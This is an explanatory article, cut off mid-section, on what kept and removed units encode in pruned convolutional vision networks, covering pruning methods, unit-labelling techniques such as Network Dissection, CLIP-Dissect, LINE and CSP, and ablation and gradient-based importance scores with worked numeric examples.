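# What kept and removed units encode in pruned vision networks

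## What is a unit in a vision network, and what does pruning remove?

Pruning removes parts of a neural network, usually after training, to make the network smaller or faster. The practice dates to 1989, when Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced a method called Optimal Brain Damage. Pruned networks often lose little accuracy. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016), Li, Kadav and colleagues removed 64% of the parameters of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. After further training, the network's error on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 6.60%, compared with 6.75% before pruning.

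An accuracy figure like this does not show what the removed parts encoded or what the remaining parts encode. Explainable AI methods can help show this by relating the inner workings of a network to things that people can understand. Applying them to a pruned network requires knowing which parts a vision network has and which of them pruning removes.

### From image to feature map

A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights that training adjusts. The layer slides each filter over the image. At every position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The results for all positions form a new grid called the feature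 map.

Take an image of four rows and four columns, in which 0 is dark and 1 is bright, and a filter of two rows and two columns with a bias of −0.5:

```
image       filter      sums       after bias and ReLU
0 0 1 1     -1  1       0 2 0      0 1.5 0
0 0 1 1     -1  1       0 2 0      0 1.5 0
0 0 1 1                 0 2 0      0 1.5 0
0 0 1 1
```

At the top left the filter covers four dark pixels, and the sum is 0. One step to the right it covers a dark and a bright pixel in each row, so the sum is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2. One step further it covers four bright pixels, where the positive and negative weights cancel out and the sum is 0 again. The feature map is therefore positive only along the vertical edge. If the bright half were on the left, the sums along the edge would be −2 and ReLU would set the whole map to 0, so this filter responds to vertical edges whose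 dark side is on the left.

A filter and its feature map make up one unit. In layers without a spatial grid, such as the fully connected layers at the end of many classifiers, a unit is a single neuron.

Filters in later layers slide over feature maps instead of pixels. Each filter has one small grid of weights, called a kernel, for every incoming map, and adds the kernels' results to make one new map. Suppose the first layer of the example has a second filter, with −1 −1 in its top row and 1 1 in its bottom row, and the same bias. It responds to horizontal edges whose dark side is on top. A filter in the next layer has a two-by-two kernel for each of the two maps, with all eight weights equal to 1 and a bias of −2.5. On a straight edge of either kind, one map contributes 3 and the other contributes nothing, so the highest output is 0.5. If only the lower right quarter of the image is bright,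 the two kinds of edge meet in a corner. Each map then contributes 2 at the best position, and the output is 1.5. The second-layer unit combines two edge units and responds more strongly to this corner than to a straight edge.

### Removing connections and removing units

For example, a layer might have four filters, A to D. If it receives two maps and uses three-by-three kernels, each filter has 18 weights and the layer has 72. The next layer might have five filters, each with four kernels, one for each map that filters A to D produce.

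Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. If it removes half of the 72 weights, filter A might keep 13, B 10, C 8 and D 5. All four filters still produce feature maps, though from fewer inputs. Structured pruning removes whole filters. Removing filter C eliminates its 18 weights and its feature map. As Li and colleagues point out, it also eliminates the next layer's kernels that take that map as input. Here, that is one kernel in each of the next layer's five filters, or 45 more weights.

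| | Dense network | Unstructured pruning of half the weights | Structured pruning of filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights in the layer | 72 | 36 | 54 |
| Units in the layer | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Incoming maps for the next layer | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Unstructured pruning can still remove all of a unit's weights. If every weight of a filter falls below the removal threshold, the filter has no inputs left and its output is the same for every image. Some methods then delete these dead units. *DADP* (2026), which removes single connections during training, deletes any convolutional filter that has lost all its weights. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes how to delete a dead neuron without changing the network's output, by first adding the neuron's constant contribution to the biases of the next layer.

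How often this happens varies. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) found no dead neurons in very small networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, even after removing 95% of the weights. But in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, Paganini and Forde (2020) pruned LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, and found that under one training procedure, unstructured pruning of the second convolutional layer removed every connection from certain incoming maps. The units that produced those maps remained, but the next layer no longer used them.

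*Connectivity Matters* (2021) reports that at extreme sparsity, at least nine in ten of the connections that survived pruning with one algorithm, LAMP, could have no effect, because pruning had broken the paths they belonged to. Researchers studying unstructured pruning therefore need to count dead and disconnected units before treating every unit as retained.

### Which weights go, and what happens afterwards

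The simplest pruning criterion is magnitude. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Given weights of 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6, it would remove −0.05 first and 0.3 next. Li and colleagues apply this idea to whole filters by adding up the absolute values of each filter's weights and removing the filters with the smallest totals. They reason that a filter with small weights tends to produce a feature map with weak activations. In their experiments, removing the smallest filters worked better than removing random filters or the largest ones.

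Weight magnitude is a crude guide to which units to prune. When Paganini and Forde pruned whole channels of LeNet, choosing them by magnitude worked only marginally better than choosing at random. They suggest that the channels may be largely interchangeable, or that some matter more than others in a way that magnitude does not measure. A low magnitude also doesn't show whether a unit responded to edges, fur or wheels. Other criteria, some based on relevance, estimate a unit's contribution to the output more directly.

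One-shot pruning removes the full target share in one step. Iterative pruning removes it over several rounds, with further training after each. A common schedule removes 20% of the remaining weights per round, which leaves 80% after one round, 64% after two and 16.8% after eight. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using the same pruning criterion and final sparsity. One-shot pruning generally did better up to about 80% sparsity, at least in convolutional networks, and iterative pruning did better beyond that.

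The further training is called fine-tuning, and much of pruning's success depends on it. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell drastically as the pruning rate rose. With 89% of the weights removed, fine-tuning restored accuracy to 66% after one-shot pruning and 68% after iterative pruning. The dense network had evidently relied on many of the removed weights, and the remaining weights had to be adjusted to compensate. Good accuracy after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the removed parts were unused.

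### The lottery ticket procedure

Fine-tuning normally starts from the weights that the dense network has learned. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, went back much further. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Give the network random initial weights and keep a record of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights with the smallest magnitudes.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its recorded initial value, and train again with the removed weights fixed at zero.

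The iterative version repeats steps 2 to 4. A "winning ticket" is a sparse network that reaches the accuracy of the dense one in no more training steps. In a small network for handwritten digits, winning tickets matched the dense network until only about 3% of the weights remained. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random starting values. These networks began to lose accuracy when 21% of the weights remained, so the pattern of connections alone could not explain the winning tickets' success. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) later found that giving all the surviving weights in a layer the same starting size worked well, as long as each weight kept its original sign.

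In deeper networks, resetting the weights to their initial values fails under standard training settings. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) therefore reset them to values from slightly later in training. For the 50-layer ResNet-50, these values came from epoch 6 of 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The network then trained to its full ImageNet accuracy with 80% of its weights missing.

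Whether a pruned network is rewound or fine-tuned can affect what its units encode. Frankle and Bau (2019) point out in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* that a rewound network can learn entirely new representations, whereas a short round of fine-tuning at a low learning rate leaves little room for this. The choice also affects which connections pruning removes. In LeNet, Paganini and Forde observed the loss of whole incoming maps when they rewound the weights but not when they fine-tuned.

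### When a unit can be examined

After structured pruning removes a unit, the network no longer produces that unit's feature map. To study what the unit encoded, researchers need a saved copy of the dense network and a record of which units pruning removed.

A retained unit can be compared before and after pruning. Unstructured pruning leaves the numbering unchanged, so the seventeenth unit of a layer is still the seventeenth. Structured pruning changes the numbering. Li and colleagues, for example, build a new, smaller network and copy the remaining weights into it. Without a table matching old positions to new ones, it would be easy to compare two different units by mistake.

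A unit that survives pruning may not encode the same thing afterwards. Suppose that structured pruning removes the vertical-edge filter from the example above. The corner unit stays in the network but loses one kernel. On the image with the bright corner, its inputs now add up to 2 at most, so the bias of −2.5 brings its output to zero. On a horizontal edge it still outputs 0.5. The unit used to respond most strongly to corners, and now, before any retraining, it responds to horizontal edges instead. Fine-tuning may change it again. Examining the unit at each stage (in the dense network, straight after pruning and after fine-tuning) separates the effect of the lost inputs from the effect of the new training.

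Unstructured pruning removes individual connections. Strictly speaking, it removes a unit only when it happens to remove all of that unit's connections. A single connection has no feature map to display or label, so its contribution is visible only in how the remaining units change when it is removed.

### Three meanings of "encode"

Asking what a unit in a vision network encodes can mean roughly three things: what information the unit carries, what information it holds in a usable form, or what information the network actually uses from it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw these distinctions for internal states in general in *Use and usability*, a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representations.

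To find out what makes a unit respond, researchers show the network many images and record when the unit is active. The first filter in the example responds to vertical edges with a dark left side. Even this simple response fits several descriptions. Baker and colleagues note that the same activity in edge-detecting cells in the brain could stand for an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture.

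Researchers usually test what information can be read out of a unit with a decoder, a simple and often linear model trained to predict some property of the image from the activations. Decoders can find information that the network has no obvious need for. Baker and colleagues cite a convolutional network trained only to classify objects, in which a linear decoder could recover an object's pose from the intermediate layers. A unit can also carry information without responding much more to one class than to the others. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) scores class selectivity by comparing a unit's average activity for its preferred class with its activity for the others, and notes that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. Polysemantic units are similarly hard to summarise because they respond to several unrelated things.

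Recording a unit's activity, or decoding a property from it, cannot show what the network uses the unit for. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a property may be decodable from a network's activity and still play no part in its behaviour. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as ablation, and the result does not always match the unit's label. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which ablating a class-selective unit lowered accuracy for particular classes, though not always for the class the unit preferred. Hu and colleagues also point out that later parts of a network can partly make up for a missing component, so a small drop in accuracy after ablation may understate what the unit was doing.

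Pruning can change one of these answers without changing the others. If it removes the corner unit from the example, the vertical-edge unit in the layer before still produces the same feature map, and a decoder can still read the edge's position from it, but no later unit uses the map. The same was true of the units that lost all their outgoing connections in Paganini and Forde's LeNet. Accuracy after pruning is evidence only about whether units are used, and only in the network after fine-tuning.

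## How can what a unit responds to be shown in pictures and words?

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of images, called probe images, through the dense network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. To rank the images, researchers reduce the unit's feature map for each image to one number, usually its mean or highest value. Marking the region of each image where the unit is most active helps show whether it responds to a dog or to the grass beneath it.

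Top-activating images need no labels, but someone has to look at them, and they can mislead because they also show whatever tends to appear alongside the unit's concept. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons. If cats often sit in the cartons, the top images look like a collection of cat pictures.

The top images also depend on the choice of probe images. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, studied two units in the last layer of ResNet-50 that recognise kinds of heron. Their probe images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs without any birds, so the top images showed dolphins and dinosaurs. Oikarinen and Weng also note that a unit may do different things at different levels of activation, and the top images leave out weaker responses.

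### Synthesizing an image

Activation maximization computes an image that excites the unit instead of searching for one. It starts from noise or a plain grey image and calculates the gradient, which measures how much the unit's activation changes when each pixel changes slightly. It then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps.

The vertical-edge filter from the earlier example has weights of −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Suppose the starting patch has four grey pixels with a value of 0.5, so the weighted sum is 0. The gradient for each pixel is its weight, so a first step of 0.1 changes the left pixels to 0.4 and the right ones to 0.6, and the sum rises to 0.4. After five steps the left side is black, the right side is white and the sum is 2, the most this filter can reach. The calculation has to use the sum before ReLU because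 the bias makes the starting total −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, leaving no gradient to follow.

The method needs no probe images, but it needs the network's weights as well as its activations, because the gradient for a unit deep in the network passes back through all the earlier layers. However, an image can excite a unit strongly without showing anything a person would recognise, and early versions, which adjusted pixels directly, often produced unrealistic pictures. Two methods from 2025, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, adjust the text prompt of an image generator instead. According to *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), this takes a lot of memory and often limits the choice to older image generators, because gradients must flow through the whole chain. The result is still a picture, which someone has to describe in words.

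### Matching activations to labelled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the step from pictures to words in *Network Dissection*. They combined several existing datasets into one called Broden, with labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, though scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

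The method treats each unit as if it were a tool for finding one concept in an image:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5% of all locations in all images. With 1,000 images and maps of 13 by 13 cells, there are 169,000 locations, and 845 of them exceed the threshold.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with intermediate values, so the pixels between two cells with activations of 0 and 4 might get 1, 2 and 3.
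4. Mark every pixel that reaches the threshold. The marked pixels form the activation mask.
5. Compare the activation mask with the mask of each concept, and calculate their intersection over union (IoU).
6. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, provided that its IoU is above 0.04.

The IoU of unit *k* and concept *c* is

```
            sum over images of |M ∩ L|
IoU(k,c) = ----------------------------
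            sum over images of |M ∪ L|
```

where M is the activation mask, L is the concept mask and the vertical bars count pixels. Suppose that in one image the unit's mask covers 40 pixels, the mask for "wheel" covers 60, and they share 20. The union is 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 pixels, so the IoU is 20/80 = 0.25. The formula adds up the pixels of all images before dividing. If the unit also marks 40 pixels in a second image, which has labelled parts but no wheels, the union grows to 120 and the score falls to 20/120, or about 0.17.

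A cutoff of 0.04 can be hard to reach because the activation mask is small by design, covering roughly 0.5% of all pixels. If a colour fills a fifth of all pixels, even a unit whose mask lies entirely within that colour can score only about 0.5/20 = 0.025. Network Dissection can therefore miss units that respond to very common concepts.

The threshold also depends on each unit's own activations, so halving them all would leave the unit's mask and label unchanged. A weakly activating unit can get as clear a label as a strongly activating one, and the label does not indicate how much the unit matters to the network. A dead unit has no top 0.5% of activations because its output is constant.

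Network Dissection's biggest limitation is its vocabulary. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit scores poorly if Broden has no label for its concept. Sometimes the available words also lead to a different reading from a person's. The method labelled one unit in a scene classifier "crosswalk", whereas a person had described it as "horizontal lines". Pixel labels are also expensive to collect. A 2020 version of Network Dissection took its masks from a segmentation model, but that model still had to be trained on labelled images. Compositional Explanations, another 2020 method, combined Broden's labels into logical formulas.

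In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), Kirill Bykov and colleagues present INVERT, which requires labels for the concepts in each image but no masks. It treats a unit as a detector that should respond more to images with a concept than to images without it. Its score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image without it. A score of 0.5 means the unit does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

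Suppose a unit's activations are 5 and 3 on two images with dogs, and 4, 1 and 0 on three images without dogs. Of the six pairs that combine an image with a dog and one without, the dog image has the higher activation in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the image with an activation of 4 shows a wolf, the formula "dog OR wolf" has an AUC of 1. INVERT searches for such combinations by keeping the best few formulas at each step and extending them.

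INVERT ranks all the images, so it accounts for weak responses that a list of top images leaves out. But it ignores where in the image the unit was active, and its labels can only combine concepts that the dataset includes. Once every image with the concept outranks every image without it, the score cannot rise, even if another label would describe the unit better.

### Describing a unit in free text

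MILAN was an early attempt to describe units without a fixed vocabulary. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Evan Hernandez and colleagues represented each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. To train the method, they collected such sets for about 20,000 units from seven networks and asked three people for each set to describe what its images had in common.

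From these descriptions, one model learns to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would use description d for image set E. Another learns p(d), the probability of the description for any unit at all. MILAN generates a list of likely descriptions and chooses the one with the highest value of

```
log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)
```

The second term favors descriptions that are specific to the unit. Hernandez and colleagues show a unit that responds to grass near animals, but not to grass alone. Suppose the first model gives "animals" a probability of 0.2 and "grass near animals" 0.1, while their general probabilities are 0.1 and 0.001. The scores are then −1.15 and −0.92, so the more specific description is chosen even though the first model gave it a lower probability.

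MILAN can describe things that Broden has no label for, such as splashes of water, but it also makes mistakes that a fixed list of labels would prevent. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, gave some units vague labels such as "similar color patterns", and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the marked region. Laura Kopf and colleagues note in *CoSy* (2024), which introduces a benchmark for unit labels, that MILAN's reliance on a special set of human descriptions also limits its use on other kinds of images.

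CLIP-Dissect, also from 2022, needs no human descriptions of units. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to images and texts that belong together. CLIP-Dissect works in three steps:

1. Use CLIP to score how well each word in a vocabulary fits each probe image. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.
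2. Run the same images through the network under study, and average the unit's feature map to get one number per image.
3. Choose the word whose scores best match the unit's activations.

The measure of "best match" makes a large difference. As a check, Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output units of ResNet-50, whose correct labels are the class names. With ordinary cosine similarity, 15.9% of the units got the right name. With a measure called SoftWPMI, 95.0% did. SoftWPMI first converts CLIP's scores into p(t | x), the probability of word t for image x, and then calculates

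```
score(t) = sum over images of log(1 + w × (p(t | x) − 1)) − log p(t)
```

The weight w is 0.998 for the unit's top image, falls gradually to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all the others. An image with a weight of 0 adds log 1 = 0 to the score. An image with a weight close to 1 adds roughly log p(t | x), so a word needs a high probability on all of the top images to score well. The last term lowers the score of words that also fit the top images of other units in the layer.

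Suppose a unit's top two images are a car and a bicycle. CLIP gives "wheel" a probability of 0.6 for the first image and 0.7 for the second, and "car" 0.3 and 0.1. If both images have a weight of 1, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.42 for "wheel" and 0.03 for "car". The unit is labeled "wheel" unless that word also fits many other units in the layer.

CLIP's broad training can make up for gaps in the probe images. Using CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs, CLIP-Dissect still identified the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed output units. Network Dissection could not have done this, since the IoU is zero for any concept missing from the images. CLIP-Dissect was also faster, labelling five layers of ResNet-50 in just under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection.

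However, averaging the feature map discards the location of the response, which makes small, local patterns harder to identify. The method also depends on which concepts CLIP can recognize. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to breast X-rays by replacing CLIP with a model trained on mammograms and their reports. Two radiologists helped compile the vocabulary of 763 concepts, about half of them specific to mammography. In their experiments, fine-tuning a network for one task could increase the number of units with some kinds of label and reduce the number with others, such as labels for breast density. This is a reason to label a pruned network's units both before and after fine-tuning.

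Oikarinen and Weng found that in the final layer of ResNet-50, units connected by higher weights tended to have more similar labels. The correlation was weak across all two million weights (0.12) and somewhat stronger among the 50,000 highest (0.26). Magnitude pruning would keep those highest weights, and therefore the connections between units with the most closely related labels.

### Searching with generated images

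CLIP-Dissect can only label a unit with words from its list. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limit with Describe-and-Dissect (DnD). A captioning model describes image crops that strongly activate the unit, and a language model condenses the captions into candidate labels. An image generator then makes pictures of each candidate, and DnD picks the label whose pictures rank highest by the unit's activation. In their comparison, DnD's label was the best explanation for a unit more than twice as often as the best rival method's label.

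DnD goes through these stages once, so a poor set of captions can leave it without a good candidate. LINE, a 2026 method, repeats the search and uses the unit's response to each guess to improve the next one. It keeps a scoreboard of concepts for each unit:

1. Measure the unit's average activation on 50 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Put the five highest-scoring class names on the scoreboard, along with five random ones to add variety.
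2. Give the scoreboard to a language model (Llama 3.1 8B) and ask for a new concept related to the highest scores.
3. Generate five images of this concept with Stable Diffusion XL, varying the camera angle and lighting.
4. Run the images through the network, and add the concept to the scoreboard with the unit's mean activation as its score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times.
6. Ask the language model for a general term that covers the top three concepts, and score it in the same way. The highest-scoring concept on the whole board becomes the label.

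Zaigrajew and colleagues show the full search for unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes. These are some of its scores:

| Step | Concept | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

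The language model first proposed that the unit responded to flat surfaces. When that scored badly, it used the weights in the list to arrive at "weightlifting", which is not an ImageNet class. Three of the ten rounds produced concepts that were already on the board. After the third round, the search concentrated on exercise equipment and mostly left out pool tables, even though they had scored high. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to follow one path, which can hide a second meaning in a polysemantic unit.

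They compared LINE with three other methods on *CoSy*, a benchmark by Kopf and colleagues that tests whether a unit responds more to generated images of its label than to ordinary images. The table gives the average AUC for 100 units per network. The last two networks are vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

| Network and training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
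|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| DINOv3, LVD-1689M | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

LINE scored highest on every network, but the conditions favoured it in several ways. It searches for labels whose generated images excite the unit, which is very close to what the benchmark measures, and LINE and the benchmark used the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its overall AUC fell to 0.93, still well ahead of the other methods. A bug in DnD's code affected its results on the two transformers. INVERT was limited to one concept per label, and allowing three raised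 its overall AUC from 0.82 to 0.88.

The repeated search also accounts for less of LINE's advantage than the method's design suggests. Taking the best class name from the starting scoreboard gave an overall AUC of 0.90, which beat CLIP-Dissect. The language model supplied the winning label for about a quarter of the units. Much of the advantage seems to come from testing labels on the unit itself.

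A second test used photographs instead of generated images. It measured how well a label predicted a unit's activations across the whole set, using an image-text model to score how well the label fitted each photograph. LINE again came first overall, with an average correlation of 0.047, followed by DnD with 0.041 and CLIP-Dissect and INVERT with 0.024 each. DnD did better than LINE on both networks trained on Places365, and INVERT with three concepts reached 0.051. All of these correlations are tiny, so a label that names what excites a unit most may explain very little of its activity on ordinary images.

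LINE is also limited by its starting list and its image generator. It did not find the concept for a unit that responds to graduation attire, and none of the class names on its starting list were related to graduation. Abstract ideas such as "weighted axis" are hard to draw, so they may score poorly even when they are right.

### Separating a concept from its surroundings

LINE would give "cat" a low score for the carton unit if pictures of cats alone did not activate it. Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) addresses the same problem by looking for images that resemble the top ones but do not activate the unit. An earlier method, FALCON, introduced such contrasting images but mainly explained groups of units. Bouanani and colleagues apply the idea to single units.

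Each top-activating image is paired with the most similar image, by CLIP embedding, among the probe images that activate the unit less than average. If the top image shows a cat in a carton, its partner might show a cat on a sofa. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, is given the top images and their partners and suggests concepts that are present in the top images but absent from the partners. CSP then uses the pairs to choose among the candidate labels.

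To make that choice, CSP subtracts from each top image's embedding the part that it shares with its partner:

```
v = a − γ (a · b) b
```

Here a is the embedding of the top image and b is the embedding of the contrasting image, both with length 1. The dot product a · b measures their similarity, and γ sets how much of the shared part to remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). CSP sums the results for all pairs, giving more weight to images that excite the unit more, and picks the label whose text embedding is closest to the total.

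A simplified example has only two dimensions, the first for "spider" and the second for "web". A top image showing both might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6), which matches "spider" better than "web". Its contrasting image shows only a spider and has the embedding (1, 0). Their similarity is 0.8. With γ = 1 the result is (0, 0.6), and with γ = 0.5 it is (0.4, 0.6). Both results match "web" better than "spider".

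Bouanani and colleagues report a real case of this kind for a feature from a sparse autoencoder. This is an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Other methods labelled the feature "spider" or "garden spider", while CSP labelled it "spider web". One of the feature's five top images shows a web without a spider. For a convolutional unit in ResNet-50, CSP gave the label "thatch palm", while SemanticLens, the method it extends, gave "resort area". SemanticLens averages the embeddings of the top images without subtracting anything.

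One test compared the methods by generating images of each label and measuring the unit's average response as a share of its highest response to any probe image. For ResNet-50, this share was 34% for CSP, 31% for CLIP-Dissect and 28% for SemanticLens. Adding the labels suggested from the contrasting images raised the shares to 41%, 39% and 34%. In ResNet-101, CSP led CLIP-Dissect by only about one percentage point, less than the margin of error. Another method, Linear Explanations, predicted activations over a whole set of photographs better than CSP did. It is designed to fit the full range of activations, whereas CSP concentrates on the strongest.

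Subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responded to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in similar landscapes. CSP subtracted so much of the "animal" component that it chose "elephant tree", a kind of plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

The same problem appeared in a network for diagnosing skin cancer, where the image-text model represents all close-up photographs of skin similarly. The two sets of images had an average similarity of 0.96, and at that similarity full subtraction leaves a vector only 28% as long as the original. Full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect on this network, while γ = 0.5 combined with the extra labels gave the best result. There is no established rule for choosing γ in advance.

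### What labelling requires before a unit is removed

All of these methods need activations from the dense network. They differ in what else they need:

| Method | Probe images | Source of the words | Gradients | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating images | Unlabelled | The viewer | No | None |
| Activation maximization | None | The viewer | Yes | None in the basic version |
| Network Dissection | With labelled segments | Broden's labels | No | None |
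| INVERT | With labels for each image | The dataset's labels and their combinations | No | None |
| MILAN | Unlabelled | Model trained on human descriptions | No | Captioning and language models |
| CLIP-Dissect | Unlabelled | Any word list | No | CLIP |
| DnD | Unlabelled | Language model | No | Captioning model, language model, image generator |
| LINE | ImageNet, for the starting scores | Class names and language model | No | Language model, image generator |
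| CSP | Unlabelled | Word list, optionally with generated labels | No | CLIP; optionally a vision-language model |

Some methods can describe a unit from its saved activations alone. CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and CSP can use one number per probe image, while Network Dissection can use the saved feature maps. Researchers who keep these records can relabel a unit long after its removal, for example with a larger vocabulary. Activation maximization, DnD and LINE must run new images through the network, so they need a complete copy of the dense network.

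Running time may also decide which method to use. LINE took about 411 seconds per unit on the scene-trained ResNet-50, most of it spent generating images. At that rate, labeling the 2,048 units of the network's last hidden layer would take almost ten days. It would be more practical to label every unit with CLIP-Dissect and use LINE only for a selection of the units that pruning will remove.

Researchers comparing a retained unit's labels before and after pruning should use the same probe images and vocabulary both times, since changing either can change the label. LINE's labels can also vary between runs because its language model generates suggestions partly at random. Labelling the dense network twice would show how often labels change without pruning.

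Units about to be removed may also be harder to label than the published results suggest. Bouanani and colleagues tested CSP on the 200 units with the highest average activation in each convolutional network. If Li and colleagues are right that filters with small weights tend to produce weak activations, pruning by filter magnitude targets units with low average activation instead.

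## How can one measure what a unit contributes to a decision?

A unit can respond strongly to dogs but have little effect on whether the network classifies an image as "dog". Researchers measure the unit's contribution to that decision by switching it off and seeing what changes, or by using the network's weights and activations to calculate its share of the output. Pruning methods can also use either kind of measure to choose which units to remove, starting with the lowest-scoring.

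### Switching a unit off

Ablation sets a unit's activation to zero and runs the rest of the network as usual. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is a weighted sum of three units that respond to fur, floppy ears and feathers. On one image their activations are 2, 1 and 1, and their weights are 1, 1 and −1, so the score is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Without the fur unit the score is 0, and without the ear unit it is 1. Without the feather unit it rises to 3, because that unit's weight is negative.

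One can also ablate a unit by setting its activation to its average over many images. If the fur unit averages 1.5, replacing its activation of 2 with 1.5 lowers the score only from 2 to 1.5. This shows how much the unit's response to this image adds beyond its usual level, whereas setting the activation to zero is closer to what structured pruning does.

For pruning, the effect of removing a unit has to be measured over many images. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, use the change in the network's loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. If units are ranked by the signed change, those whose removal lowers the loss go first. The absolute change instead counts any large effect as importance, whether it helps or harms, and pruning by it gave better accuracy in their experiments.

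Ablation is slow. Ranking the 4,224 convolutional feature maps in VGG-16 takes 4,224 runs over the images, and removing just one map can change the ranking of the rest. Ablating one unit at a time also misses redundancy, because if two units have the same function, removing either one may change very little.

### Estimating the effect from the gradient

Molchanov and colleagues avoid these repeated runs by estimating the effect of ablation from the gradient. Here the gradient measures how much the loss C changes when a unit's activation h changes slightly. Removing the unit changes its activation by −h, so the estimated size of the change in loss is

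```
|ΔC| ≈ |∂C/∂h × h|
```

The Taylor score is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve with a straight line. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all units for an image. For a feature map, the method averages the products of activation and gradient over all positions, takes the absolute value, and averages over images. Effects with opposite signs at different positions therefore cancel out.

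In the dog example, we can apply the same calculation to the score instead of the loss. Each unit's gradient is its weight, so the products are 2, 1 and −1. Ablation subtracts exactly these amounts from the score, because the score is a plain sum.

The Taylor estimate can be wrong for units with ReLU. For a bright corner, the corner unit from the first section receives 2 from each of its two edge maps, and its bias of −2.5 brings the output to 1.5. The estimate for removing one of the maps is a drop of 2, but the output cannot fall below zero, so the real drop is 1.5. If ReLU has already set a unit to zero, the gradient through it is also zero, so the estimate assigns no contribution to an input that keeps the unit off.

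Optimal Brain Damage (1989) started from the same expansion but used the second-order term, which describes how the curve bends. After enough training, the first-order term averages roughly zero over the images, so it seemed to carry no information. Molchanov and colleagues take its absolute value for each image before averaging, so positive and negative values don't cancel. In their implementation, scoring units by Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long as using the Taylor score. The Taylor score also worked better than weight size or activation size for pruning networks adapted to recognise bird and flower species.

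### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides up the output score itself. It starts with the score for one class and works back to the image. At each step, a unit *j* hands its relevance down to the units *i* that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

```
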